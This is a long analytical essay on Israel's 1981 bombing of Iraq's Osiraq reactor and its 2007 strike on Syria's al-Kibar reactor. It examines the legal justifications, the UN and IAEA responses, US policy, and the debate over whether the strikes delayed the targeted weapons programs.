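On Sunday 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, bombed the reactor in less than two minutes. They killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, Damien Chaussepied. Israel later agreed to pay restitution to Chaussepied's family. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected foreign workers to be away, but hundreds were reportedly still at the plant. Yadlin writes that Israel destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors "without casualties", but for the Iraqi raid this can only be true of Israel's own forces.

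Begin took responsibility at a press conference two days later. He called the raid anticipatory self-defence and said Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it. On 15 June he told American television viewers that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel".

This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. In INSS's version, Israel must not let hostile countries that call for its destruction develop a nuclear capability that they could use against it. The doctrine does not require that an attack be imminent, or even that the enemy has decided to build a bomb. It is also informal, and no law obliges an Israeli government to follow it. Yadlin, who supports the raid, doubts that the doctrine will work indefinitely, because Israel's enemies have learned from Osiraq to disperse, hide and defend their plants.

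### What Israel claimed afterwards

Some of Israel's claims after the raid went well beyond what anyone knew at the time. According to Country Studies, a reference series, the Israeli government announced that it had learned from "sources of unquestioned reliability" that Iraq was producing nuclear bombs at Osiraq. The reactor had never run, so Iraq could not have been producing bombs with it.

Israel also said it had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor that inspectors had missed. It later corrected the depth to 4 metres. Eklund told the Council that inspectors knew the space well. It was a vault for the machinery that moved the control rods. Because technicians had to be able to enter it, thick concrete and steel shielded it from the reactor's radiation, so nobody could have made plutonium there.

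Begin forecast that Iraq would have had three to five bombs within two to four years, presenting the worst case as an expectation. With Eklund's ceiling of 8 kg of plutonium a year, and 4 kg per bomb (the US Department of Energy's figure), Iraq could in theory have made material for two bombs a year. But it would have needed a full uranium blanket from the start, a working reprocessing plant, and some way to get rid of both the inspectors and the French.

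After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Israeli specialists told the Los Angeles Times that without the raid Iraq would by then have made enough plutonium at Osiraq for nuclear weapons. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* reports the conflicting estimates of 1981 and adds that Iraq later proved to have been within a year of obtaining a weapon. If this refers to 1981, it contradicts Israel's own head of military intelligence. If it refers to a later date, it describes a program that Iraq pursued after the raid and so cannot justify Begin's decision. Whether the raid delayed Iraq at all is also disputed. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it did so substantially.

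The evidence available in 1981 supported part of Israel's case. Iraq was openly hostile, was interested in making nuclear weapons, and had bought a reactor whose fuel was weapons grade. The Americans had reached the same conclusions. But the evidence did not show that Iraq was building a bomb or that the danger would become unmanageable that summer.

### The Security Council

The Security Council discussed the raid over nine meetings. Iraq's delegate said Israel wanted to hide its own nuclear weapons and keep Arab countries from acquiring scientific knowledge. France said the reactor was for research. Britain did not believe Iraq could make fissile material for weapons, and its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called the raid a grave breach of international law. Syria wanted the Council to also condemn the United States for arming Israel.

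Eklund said that the IAEA had found no breach by Iraq, but that Israel, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had not trusted its findings and had attacked. He concluded that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor. His inspectors had just returned from Baghdad without seeing the damaged fuel store. There might have been unexploded bombs nearby, and Iraq would let the inspectors in only if they signed a waiver freeing it from all responsibility, which they could not do.

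On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime, and calls on Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future. It also affirms that Iraq and all other states have the right to peaceful nuclear programs. The preamble notes that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that inspectors had applied safeguards there satisfactorily, while Israel had not joined the treaty.

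The Council considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" for the destruction, for which Israel had acknowledged responsibility. It named no sum or deadline and created no body to decide what Israel owed. Iraq was still demanding compensation in 2009. The Council also called on Israel to urgently place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Shafaq News reports that the resolution also called on Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resolution contains no such request.

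The resolution neither imposed nor threatened sanctions, and it did not say what would follow if Israel ignored it. The Council expressed deep concern about the danger to international peace, but it did not formally find a threat to the peace or an act of aggression, a step that normally precedes sanctions under the Charter. For follow-up, the Council asked only that the secretary-general keep it informed.

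The resolution also does not explain its legal reasoning. It quotes the Charter's ban on force and finds a clear violation, but never mentions Article 51, self-defence or imminence. Lawyers can therefore cite it whether they think states may never use force before an armed attack or may do so when one is about to occur. It is harder to reconcile with the view that a state may attack a program years in advance because the chance might not come again.

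### The General Assembly and the IAEA

The General Assembly used stronger language in Resolution 36/27, adopted on 13 November 1981, which condemned a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression" and demanded prompt and adequate compensation for the damage and the deaths. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the demand was not binding on Israel.

The IAEA was the only one of the three bodies to impose a penalty. Its Board of Governors condemned the raid on 12 June and asked the agency's General Conference to consider suspending Israel's membership rights. In September the conference also condemned the raid and cut off technical assistance to Israel, but it voted down a proposal by some members to expel the country. The United States argued that the raid had not breached the agency's statute and that punishing Israel would harm the agency and the wider effort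 against proliferation.

The dispute lasted much longer at the agency than at the Council. In September 1982 the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegation walked out. *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, Wilson Center, 2021) reports that the United States did not fully return until February 1983, after the agency had clarified Israel's status. The country with the most influence over Israel therefore withdrew from the inspection agency for several months to protest how members had treated Israel, not Israel's attack on a site under inspection.

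### Washington draws a line

The raid surprised the Reagan administration, though Lewis had warned the Carter administration several times in 1980. US Embassy Tel Aviv's *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) records Lewis's complaint about a gap in Washington's "institutional memory". The gap soon became a reason to treat Israel leniently. Feith advised that Reagan's public statements must take account of the earlier exchanges, because Israel might otherwise reveal how much the Americans had known.

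US officials disagreed about how harshly to respond. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to punish Israel. According to a 10 June report (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1981), his department prepared options that included cutting economic aid, suspending arms sales, demanding international oversight of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, and compensating Iraq. In *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility*, Tanter (1981) recommended a "middle course" that would distance Washington from the raid without extreme punishment. On 12 June Reagan approved a strategy from Secretary of State Alexander Haig. The United States would condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid* (Stoessel, 1981).

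Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador to the UN, followed that strategy in the Council. She said that the raid had shocked her government and that Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means. She quoted Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have thought it was defending itself, and said that Washington would accept no decision that was unfairly punitive or harmed Israel's basic interests. She thanked Iraq's foreign minister for his cooperation in the negotiations. According to a US intelligence assessment from July, released by the National Security Archive (1981), this American-Iraqi cooperation disappointed the Soviets.

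The one material American penalty was a delay in the delivery of F-16s. Israel had agreed to use American aircraft only for legitimate self-defence or internal security, so the administration held back four jets while it reviewed whether the raid had broken that agreement. It never had to settle that question, and on 15 June Richard Allen, the national security adviser, told Reagan that the law did not require a finding and advised him to treat the matter as political. Deliveries resumed after about two months.

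Israel faced unanimous condemnation, lost some technical assistance, and received a few aircraft late. Yadlin calls the response fairly moderate. Israeli opponents of the raid had overestimated its political consequences, at least in the short run, and Begin had judged them more accurately. The raid also damaged the inspection system, but the harm fell mostly on others.

### Israel's legal case and the answers to it

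Israel's main argument was anticipatory self-defence. It claimed that Article 51 preserves an older right to act before an attack arrives, and that a small country facing a nuclear-armed enemy cannot be expected to wait for the first bomb. The last point clearly has force, but even those who accept a right to act early usually require that someone be preparing an attack. In June 1981 Iraq had no nuclear weapon and, as far as anyone has shown, no plan to use one. Israel also could not meet Webster's test of "no moment for deliberation", because its cabinet had deliberated for years and had approved the attack eight months before.

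Israel's case is stronger under the widest reading of imminence. Israel could easily show that Iraq had a record of hostility. In Washington in August 1980, Iraqi officials told the Americans that Iraq had been at war with Israel since 1948. But how soon Iraq could make a bomb was in dispute, with Israel's own estimates ranging from one year to ten.

Israel's claim that no other means remained was the weakest part of its case. Israel could say that it had appealed to France and Italy for years without success. It had little reason to expect more from the new French president, François Mitterrand, whose foreign minister had said in May that France would honour its contracts. But France had already agreed to supervise the reactor for ten years and had secretly taken steps to make the fuel harder to misuse. Reagan wrote in his diary that Begin should have told him and the French, because they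 could have done something to remove the threat.

The French measures badly weaken Israel's claim of necessity if it is judged by the actual facts, but they may not if it is judged by what Israel could reasonably have known, since Israel may never have heard of them. In that case, French secrecy could have made the attack more likely by hiding the best evidence that Israel did not need it. Even on this more generous test, though, Israel could have waited at least until Iraq had the rest of the fuel.

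Another argument was that Israel and Iraq were still at war, so bombing the reactor was one more operation in that war. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and had never signed a ceasefire or recognised it, as Reagan pointed out. But the UN Charter restricts the use of force whether or not the parties consider themselves at war, and the two countries were not fighting in June 1981. The argument would also have entitled Iraq to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona, which Israel would almost certainly not have accepted.

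The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato later defended the raid on grounds that do not depend on imminence. Article 2(4) forbids force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and he argued that Israel had violated neither, since it took no land from Iraq and did not try to control its government. But the article also forbids force in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, and Resolution 487 quotes that clause. A defender must therefore show that destroying the reactor served those purposes, perhaps by preventing a nuclear war. The Council, which has primary responsibility for peace under the Charter, had found that the raid endangered both peace and the safeguards system. D'Amato's reading would also permit many other brief bombing raids, as long as the attacker did not take land or try to control the government.

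### Whether later praise changed the law

Opinion of the raid improved a good deal over time. During the 1991 Gulf War, 100 of the 120 members of Israel's parliament signed a letter thanking Begin. In 2002, American supporters of invading Iraq cited Osiraq as a precedent. In 2005, former president Bill Clinton said that in retrospect the raid was "a really good thing."

This is weak evidence of a change in the law. Customary law can change when states act in a new way and generally accept that the new conduct is lawful. Clinton was praising the raid's result, and he had already left office. A person can be glad that Saddam Hussein had no bomb in 1991 and still think that Israel broke the Charter in 1981. Much of the praise also assumes that the raid kept him from having one. Gill's standard is stricter, requiring nearly all states to accept an exception for nuclear programs. No such acceptance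 followed the raid, and the Council never withdrew its condemnation.

In 2018, 37 years after he bombed the reactor, Yadlin still listed among the risks of such an attack that the international community regards it as aggression and may respond with sanctions. Even he does not claim that the law has changed. But Osiraq did give later governments another kind of precedent, because they could see that the condemnation had done Israel little harm.

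## What the Osiraq raid did to Iraq's program

Osiraq appealed to later governments partly because the condemnation had done Israel little harm, but mainly because they thought the raid had worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the National Security Council staff quoted by Reiter, thought the raid had only slowed Iraq down, but by enough that Saddam Hussein had no bomb when he fought Iran or invaded Kuwait. Sanctions and inspections then stopped him from ever getting one.

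Outsiders saw very little in the 1980s that contradicted this belief. The reactor lay in ruins, France declined to rebuild it, and Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors could confirm the damage, as Iraq wanted. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later ran its weapons program, warned Saddam that leaving the treaty would look like an admission. He said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

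### What came to light after 1991

During the Gulf War the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites. Many of the bombs missed, according to Fuhrmann, and some facilities escaped because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the war found that it had spent years trying to enrich uranium in secret. It had worked on gas centrifuges and electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to pull lighter uranium atoms away from heavier ones. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived the war largely intact, and in January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at it to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections.

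Iraq's centrifuge program had not brought the country to the verge of a bomb when the war stopped it, though writers often say that Iraq was that close. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997.

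*The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Betts, gives a much shorter time, saying that Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait. Iraq could hardly have enriched enough uranium with centrifuges by then. It might have come closer by diverting the enriched uranium it still held under IAEA supervision, which probably included the French fuel the raid had left in place.

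More evidence emerged after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, from memoirs by Iraqi scientists and government records captured by American forces. The Duelfer Report, produced by the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, says Iraq turned to secret enrichment in the mid-1980s. In the passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it attributes the change to the raid and to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. The scientists mostly date the start of the secret effort to the months just after the raid. Both dates could be right, since Iraq explored several methods of enrichment before it settled on one. An Arms Control Association article that draws on the captured records concludes that Osiraq never gave Iraq the basis for a bomb, and argues that Iraq and Israel both overrated what the reactor could do.

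The scientists are imperfect witnesses. Imad Khadduri claims that Iraq had no weapons program before the raid, while Khidhir Hamza writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Reiter thinks Khadduri probably overstates his case. Hamza gives the most detail on much of the early program, but Albright, who once wrote an article with him, later concluded that Hamza had started to exaggerate his experiences.

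### Whether Osiraq could have produced a bomb

Reiter used these accounts in 2005 to argue that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's program. He first points out that Osiraq used ordinary water and had few neutrons to spare for turning uranium into plutonium. By contrast, the graphite reactor that France refused to sell Iraq could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year.

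Estimates of how much plutonium the Osiraq reactor could make varied enormously, even assuming nobody interfered. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who published a defence of the raid in 2004. The last column below shows how long the reactor would take to produce 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, at each rate.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
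| CIA | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq (1979) | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |

These figures support Reiter's argument less than he implies. If the reactor had started at the beginning of 1982 and made plutonium without interruption, even at the CIA's rate Iraq would have had 8 kg by the start of 1990, seven months before it invaded Kuwait. At the rate Iraq expected, it would have had that much in 1986. The Congressional Research Service thought the reactor would most likely take 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead. Unless that estimate is right, the reactor's poor design does not by itself show that the raid achieved little, because someone would also have had to stop the Iraqis from making plutonium.

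Reiter next argues that France would have done so by cutting off the fuel. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Each rod was a metre long and weighed up to 20 kg. Operators would also have had to rearrange the core, shut down the reactor and falsify its records while French technicians on site filed daily reports.

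Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for a few months in 1980, after the Iranian raid, and could use a wartime blackout to blind any cameras. But making plutonium consumes extra fuel, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed the extra demand even if nobody had seen the rods being moved. If Iraq had expelled the foreigners and run the reactor alone, it would soon have run out of fuel. Khadduri calls the whole idea "delusional", partly for this reason.

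The fuel supply is the strongest part of Reiter's case because it does not depend on inspectors catching a violation, though it does depend on France acting on what it knew. Reiter infers that France would have been firm because it had earlier refused to sell the graphite reactor and later refused to rebuild Osiraq, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. The refusal to rebuild is weaker evidence than he allows, because by then Israel had shown that it might bomb a new reactor too. Iraq's obligation to admit French technicians would also have ended in 1989, more than a year before the Gulf War.

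France had also tried to change the fuel. In the late 1970s it developed Caramel, a reactor fuel that contained only about 7% uranium-235 and could not be used in a bomb, and it wanted to send Iraq this instead of the 93% fuel. Iraq refused, and Caramel was not yet commercially available, so France kept to the original contract. In December 1981, after the raid, France decided to insist on Caramel, and it soon announced that any rebuilt reactor would get no other fuel. Reiter thinks France might have done this even without the raid, since President Mitterrand wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. But his government had at first promised to honour existing contracts, and nobody has shown why it changed its mind.

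Iraq had jailed Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back, told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with", and made a secret nuclear weapon the goal. Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. An essay by Colonel Patrick Sullivan for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a tenfold increase in both, so the scale of the growth is uncertain. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide the heat the plants gave off, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

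Some of this growth might have happened even if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and Reiter reports that the Iranian revolution had already made Iraq more interested in a bomb.

### A program that the raid set off

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, had better evidence on Iraq's activities before the raid because she used several new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists who had worked on the program. Her paper *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) describes Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability before June 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Saddam wanted the option of a bomb, but Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget devoted to building one. Three months after the raid, he set up a well-funded secret weapons program, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom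 on Osirak* (2012). Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack triggered a covert program that had not existed before.

She writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the same year, that Iraq wanted to use Osiraq to learn how to make plutonium for weapons, in case it later acquired an unsafeguarded reactor better suited to the job. In her account, which differs from both sides' in 1981, Iraq did not intend to make the plutonium at Osiraq itself. If she is right, Israel judged Iraq's long-term ambition fairly well but was wrong about the reactor's purpose.

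Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects mixed because it forced Iraq off the plutonium route and onto enrichment, which was harder and took longer. Betts doubts that the raid caused this delay. Before Iraq could use plutonium from Osiraq, it would have had to plan, build and run a reprocessing plant, and in a passage that Media Matters quotes, he says this was unlikely to have been much faster than enrichment.

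Her finding affects the attack condition set out earlier, in which d is the share of the harm that an attack averts. If a raid turns a vague ambition into a well-funded program, d can fall below zero, making the attack a mistake even if it has no other downside. Whether that happened in Iraq depends on what Saddam would have done without the raid. Reiter accepts that effective inspections at Osiraq might eventually have driven Iraq to start a secret program anyway, but he thinks it would probably have started later than it did.

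### Whether Iraq could have had plutonium by 1990

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Tamsett argues that the raid was the reason, because it forced Iraq to turn to enrichment, where it could not solve the supply and engineering problems. Without the raid, Iraq might have had enough plutonium for a bomb by 1990, even by the CIA's low estimate of the reactor's output. Tamsett adds that Iraq could have spent its enrichment money on secret reactors.

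The evidence on secret reactors favours Reiter. Iraq planned one, Project 182, which it began in 1985 after France declined to rebuild Osiraq. According to one account, Iraq had essentially abandoned the project by 1988 because electromagnetic separation was competing for resources. The IAEA reported in 1997 that the reactor never got beyond "theoretical studies". The Iraqis had also planned to salvage pumps, generators and heat exchangers for the new reactor from the wreck of Osiraq, so without the raid they would have had to find those parts elsewhere.

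Reiter also argues persuasively that 8 kg of plutonium in 1990 would probably not have given Saddam a usable weapon during the Gulf War. By 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator, or how to make a bomb small enough for an aircraft or missile, and they would have needed to solve these problems for a plutonium bomb too. The plutonium would still have been dangerous, because a government with bomb material might have worked faster on the remaining problems, and its neighbours would have had to assume that it was doing so.

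French government files could settle much of this if they show whether France had decided on Caramel before the raid and what it planned to do if it caught Iraq misusing the reactor. Iraqi orders or budgets from before June 1981 for a large reprocessing plant would support Tamsett, because Iraq could not have used much plutonium without one. Records of Saddam's private discussions might show whether he wanted a bomb urgently for reasons unrelated to the raid, such as the war with Iran.

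For now, Tamsett's case is weaker. It assumes Iraq could have deceived the inspectors and the French for about four years, based on Iraq's own estimate of the reactor's output, or eight years, based on the CIA's. In 1998 Hamza and Albright wrote that the Iraqis believed they could remove uranium between inspections and defeat the cameras, but in 2003 Hamza conceded that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor".

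### What sixteen attacks can show

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known attack on nuclear facilities since 1941, along with the attacks that governments had seriously considered and dropped. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used the cases up to 2000 to test statistically when states attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programs of countries without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do either when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

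Past violent conflict has an estimated coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. In a logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, this would mean that past conflict multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to more than 120. The size of the effect would therefore be very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether another reasonable model would give a different answer.

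In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on China and North Korea, or with India's decision not to bomb Kahuta. One explanation is that most of the attacks took place during wars. An attacker already at war with its target has much less retaliation to fear, so the wartime cases are weak evidence of what deters governments in peacetime.

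Their second study examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targeted programs. The wartime attacks were less effective because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program, but set back production by only a few months. The peacetime attacks caused fairly modest delays. Part of the delay may come from suppliers refusing to help, as France did with Iraq's program after the raid (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

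By their count, however, only two attacks since 1941 took place in peacetime, Israel's raids on Osiraq and al-Kibar. The finding about peacetime delays therefore rests on two raids, and Reiter disputes the effect of one. The wartime attacks are not independent of one another, since attackers often returned to the same sites. Fuhrmann's own list of attacks covers only the programs of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. To measure any of the delays, a researcher must also estimate when the target would have had a bomb without the attack, and Reiter and Tamsett disagree about that estimate.

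In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They did not rule out an attack, so the strikes of June 2025 do not prove them wrong, but the strikes illustrate how little we can predict from so few cases.

They also found that the attacks that delayed a program came well before it posed an imminent threat, when an attack is hardest to justify legally. Yadlin later described much the same problem. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief offers a possible reason why early attacks work better. A country that has barely begun may find it too expensive to rebuild and may struggle to find suppliers. A country that can already produce its own fissile material can rebuild faster, and its leaders may decide they need a bomb to prevent another attack. She presents this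 as a hypothesis, and Iraq doesn't fit it well. In 1981 Iraq had no dedicated weapons program and depended on France for its reactor, but it responded to the raid by trying much harder to build a bomb.

### The preventive war paradox

Scott Silverstone, a professor of international relations at West Point, uses Osiraq as one of his examples of a "preventive war paradox". As Sullivan explains it in his Modern War Institute essay, a successful preventive attack can leave the attacker less secure in the long run. The target may work harder on a deterrent, and other states may come to see the attacker as a threat and become less willing to cooperate with it. Silverstone thinks a pre-emptive attack does the attacker much less political damage, because other states accept it as self-defence.

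Iraq's response to the Osiraq raid is a good example of how a preventive strike can backfire. By the late 1980s, Israel faced a larger and better hidden program than the one it had bombed. That program ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which had nothing to do with the raid. The case is weaker evidence that preventive strikes bring serious political penalties, since those Israel faced were mild.

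An attacker may also become less secure without noticing. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a successful raid can create a false sense of security while the target continues its program in secret. This mistake can last a long time. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* criticises Yadlin for writing that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. For Iraq, his claim leaves out the decade between the raid and the Gulf War.

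Sullivan thinks the way to avoid the paradox is to attack only as a last resort, but he doubts that anyone can tell when a nuclear program has reached that point. Striking at the last moment would require near-perfect intelligence, so a state has a strong incentive to act early. Because every weapons program draws on civil nuclear research, a sufficiently cautious state could justify attacking a peaceful program, and Sullivan thinks Israel did this at Osiraq. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests the reactor was less peaceful than Sullivan thinks, since Iraq was using it to prepare for a later weapons option.

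## The 2007 strike on Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Sullivan's worry that a cautious state may bomb a peaceful program applies much less to this raid than to the one on Osiraq. Iraq had bought its reactor openly and let inspectors see it, while Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA despite being obliged to declare it. Israel and the United States agreed that the building was a reactor but disagreed about whether that was enough to justify bombing it.

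### How analysts identified the reactor

American suspicions grew slowly, according to unnamed intelligence and administration officials who briefed reporters on 24 April 2008 (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). From 2001 the United States collected information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and high-ranking Syrians, which analysts later traced back to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where it was happening. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project around Deir ez-Zor, and satellite images of the area showed a large building with no obvious purpose. Syria had already finished the building's exterior, and analysts could see none of the heavy ventilation, power supply or cooling equipment that would suggest a reactor.

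Photographs taken inside the building confirmed in spring 2007 that it was a reactor. Officials would not say where the photographs came from. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells the journalist David Makovsky's account, in which Mossad agents copied them in Vienna in March 2007 from a computer belonging to Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Another account describes Israeli agents breaking into a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July, which would be too late to explain the material that the Mossad's chief showed Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, says only that Israel conducted "an operation with a Syrian scientist".

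The Americans had dozens of these photographs and matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images to make sure that both showed the same building. Some of the photographs were taken before Syria added thin outer walls and a false roof, when the building had much the same profile as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Others showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the openings in its top for fuel and control rods, which were arranged similarly to Yongbyon's.

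Both were gas-graphite reactors, in which carbon dioxide carries away the heat and graphite slows the neutrons. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant, and the design is good at producing plutonium. Iraq had first requested this type from France.

The analysts also tested other explanations. No power lines left the building, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The site lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station. The analysts considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use, but concluded that it was for Syria and that North Korea was doing the work for cash. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, an old British plant, and that Syria could have copied it without help. The officials answered that they had evidence of North Koreans working at the site,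 and that only North Korea had built such reactors in the previous 35 years.

### What the Americans could not find

To build a bomb, Syria would have needed fuel, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design as well as the reactor, and the officials could not show reporters any of these. One reporter pointed out that Yongbyon has a reprocessing plant next to its reactor. An official replied that there was none in the region of al-Kibar and agreed that the project "makes no sense without that".

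The gap puzzled Israeli officials too. An adviser to Israel's National Security Council told the Guardian in June 2008 that Syria had planned to give Iran a share of the plutonium. The Bush administration did not endorse this claim, and Al Majalla notes that neither Washington nor the IAEA has established such an arrangement among the three countries.

American intelligence agencies had told President Bush that the reactor was meant for a weapons program, but they had low confidence that Syria had such a program. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and that confidence later rose.

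The officials believed that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, because they could think of no other reason for it to accept the expense and political risk. They gave this inference only "low confidence" because they had little direct evidence for it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was firmer, claiming "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

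A confidence rating describes how much evidence supports an estimate of p, the probability of a weapon in the attack condition, so an analyst can think a weapon likely and still have low confidence. When the evidence is thin, one new report may change the estimate a lot. That is a good reason to wait if there is time, but Israel thought there was almost no time left.

### Two thresholds

Israel saw the imminent start-up of a reactor of this type in Syria as the threshold of danger. Yadlin recalls that Israel's leaders asked whether the building was really a reactor for military purposes, when it would start, and how President Bashar al-Assad would respond to its destruction. Israeli military intelligence thought Israel had about two months. The Americans estimated a similar schedule. By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pump house and pipeline that would bring cooling water from the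 Euphrates, and outside observers had no further signs of progress to watch for. Syria could in theory have started the reactor at any moment, although the Americans expected weeks or months of testing first.

As at Osiraq, Israel's deadline was the last date on which it thought it could safely bomb the reactor. Syria would have needed longer than that to build a bomb, because it still had to run the reactor, let the fuel cool, and reprocess the fuel in a plant that nobody had found.

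Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor, and Bush refused. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that the intelligence did not definitely establish that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, and that he preferred diplomacy. At the 2008 briefing, an administration official said that Washington had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. The United States therefore agreed with Israel that the reactor should never run, but wanted better evidence of a weapons program before doing the bombing itself.

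If Washington had exposed the reactor, Syria could have moved air defences to the site or rushed to load the fuel, and Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise. An ultimatum could also have failed, but it might have worked, and inspectors could then have examined the building intact. Israel attacked before anyone tried either approach, so nobody knows what would have happened.

The official said that Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light" from Washington. He added that the administration understood Israel's action and regarded the reactor as a threat to regional peace. Bush's doubts had kept him from ordering a strike, but he did not condemn Israel, an ally, for carrying one out.

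### Why secrecy made restraint easier

Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. In an essay for INSS that month, Yadlin explains that Israel worried less about the raid than about a war afterwards. Syria shared a border with Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. It had also gained confidence from the 2006 war, which many saw as a victory over Israel for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Israel's silence gave Assad "room for denial", so he did not have to respond. He took the opportunity and described the target as an empty, unfinished military building.

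The United States briefed 22 senior members of Congress in September and October 2007 but told the public nothing for seven months, because it feared that confirmation would put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. Leading members of Congress complained about this "veil of secrecy", according to The Washington Times (2008).

Secrecy suited Syria as well as Israel, because Assad could not complain about losing the reactor without admitting that he had built it in breach of his obligations to the IAEA. Iraq could complain in 1981 because its reactor was legal and declared. But secrecy may not fully explain why Assad did not retaliate. He may have expected to lose a war, and he still did not attack Israel after the Americans published their evidence in April 2008.

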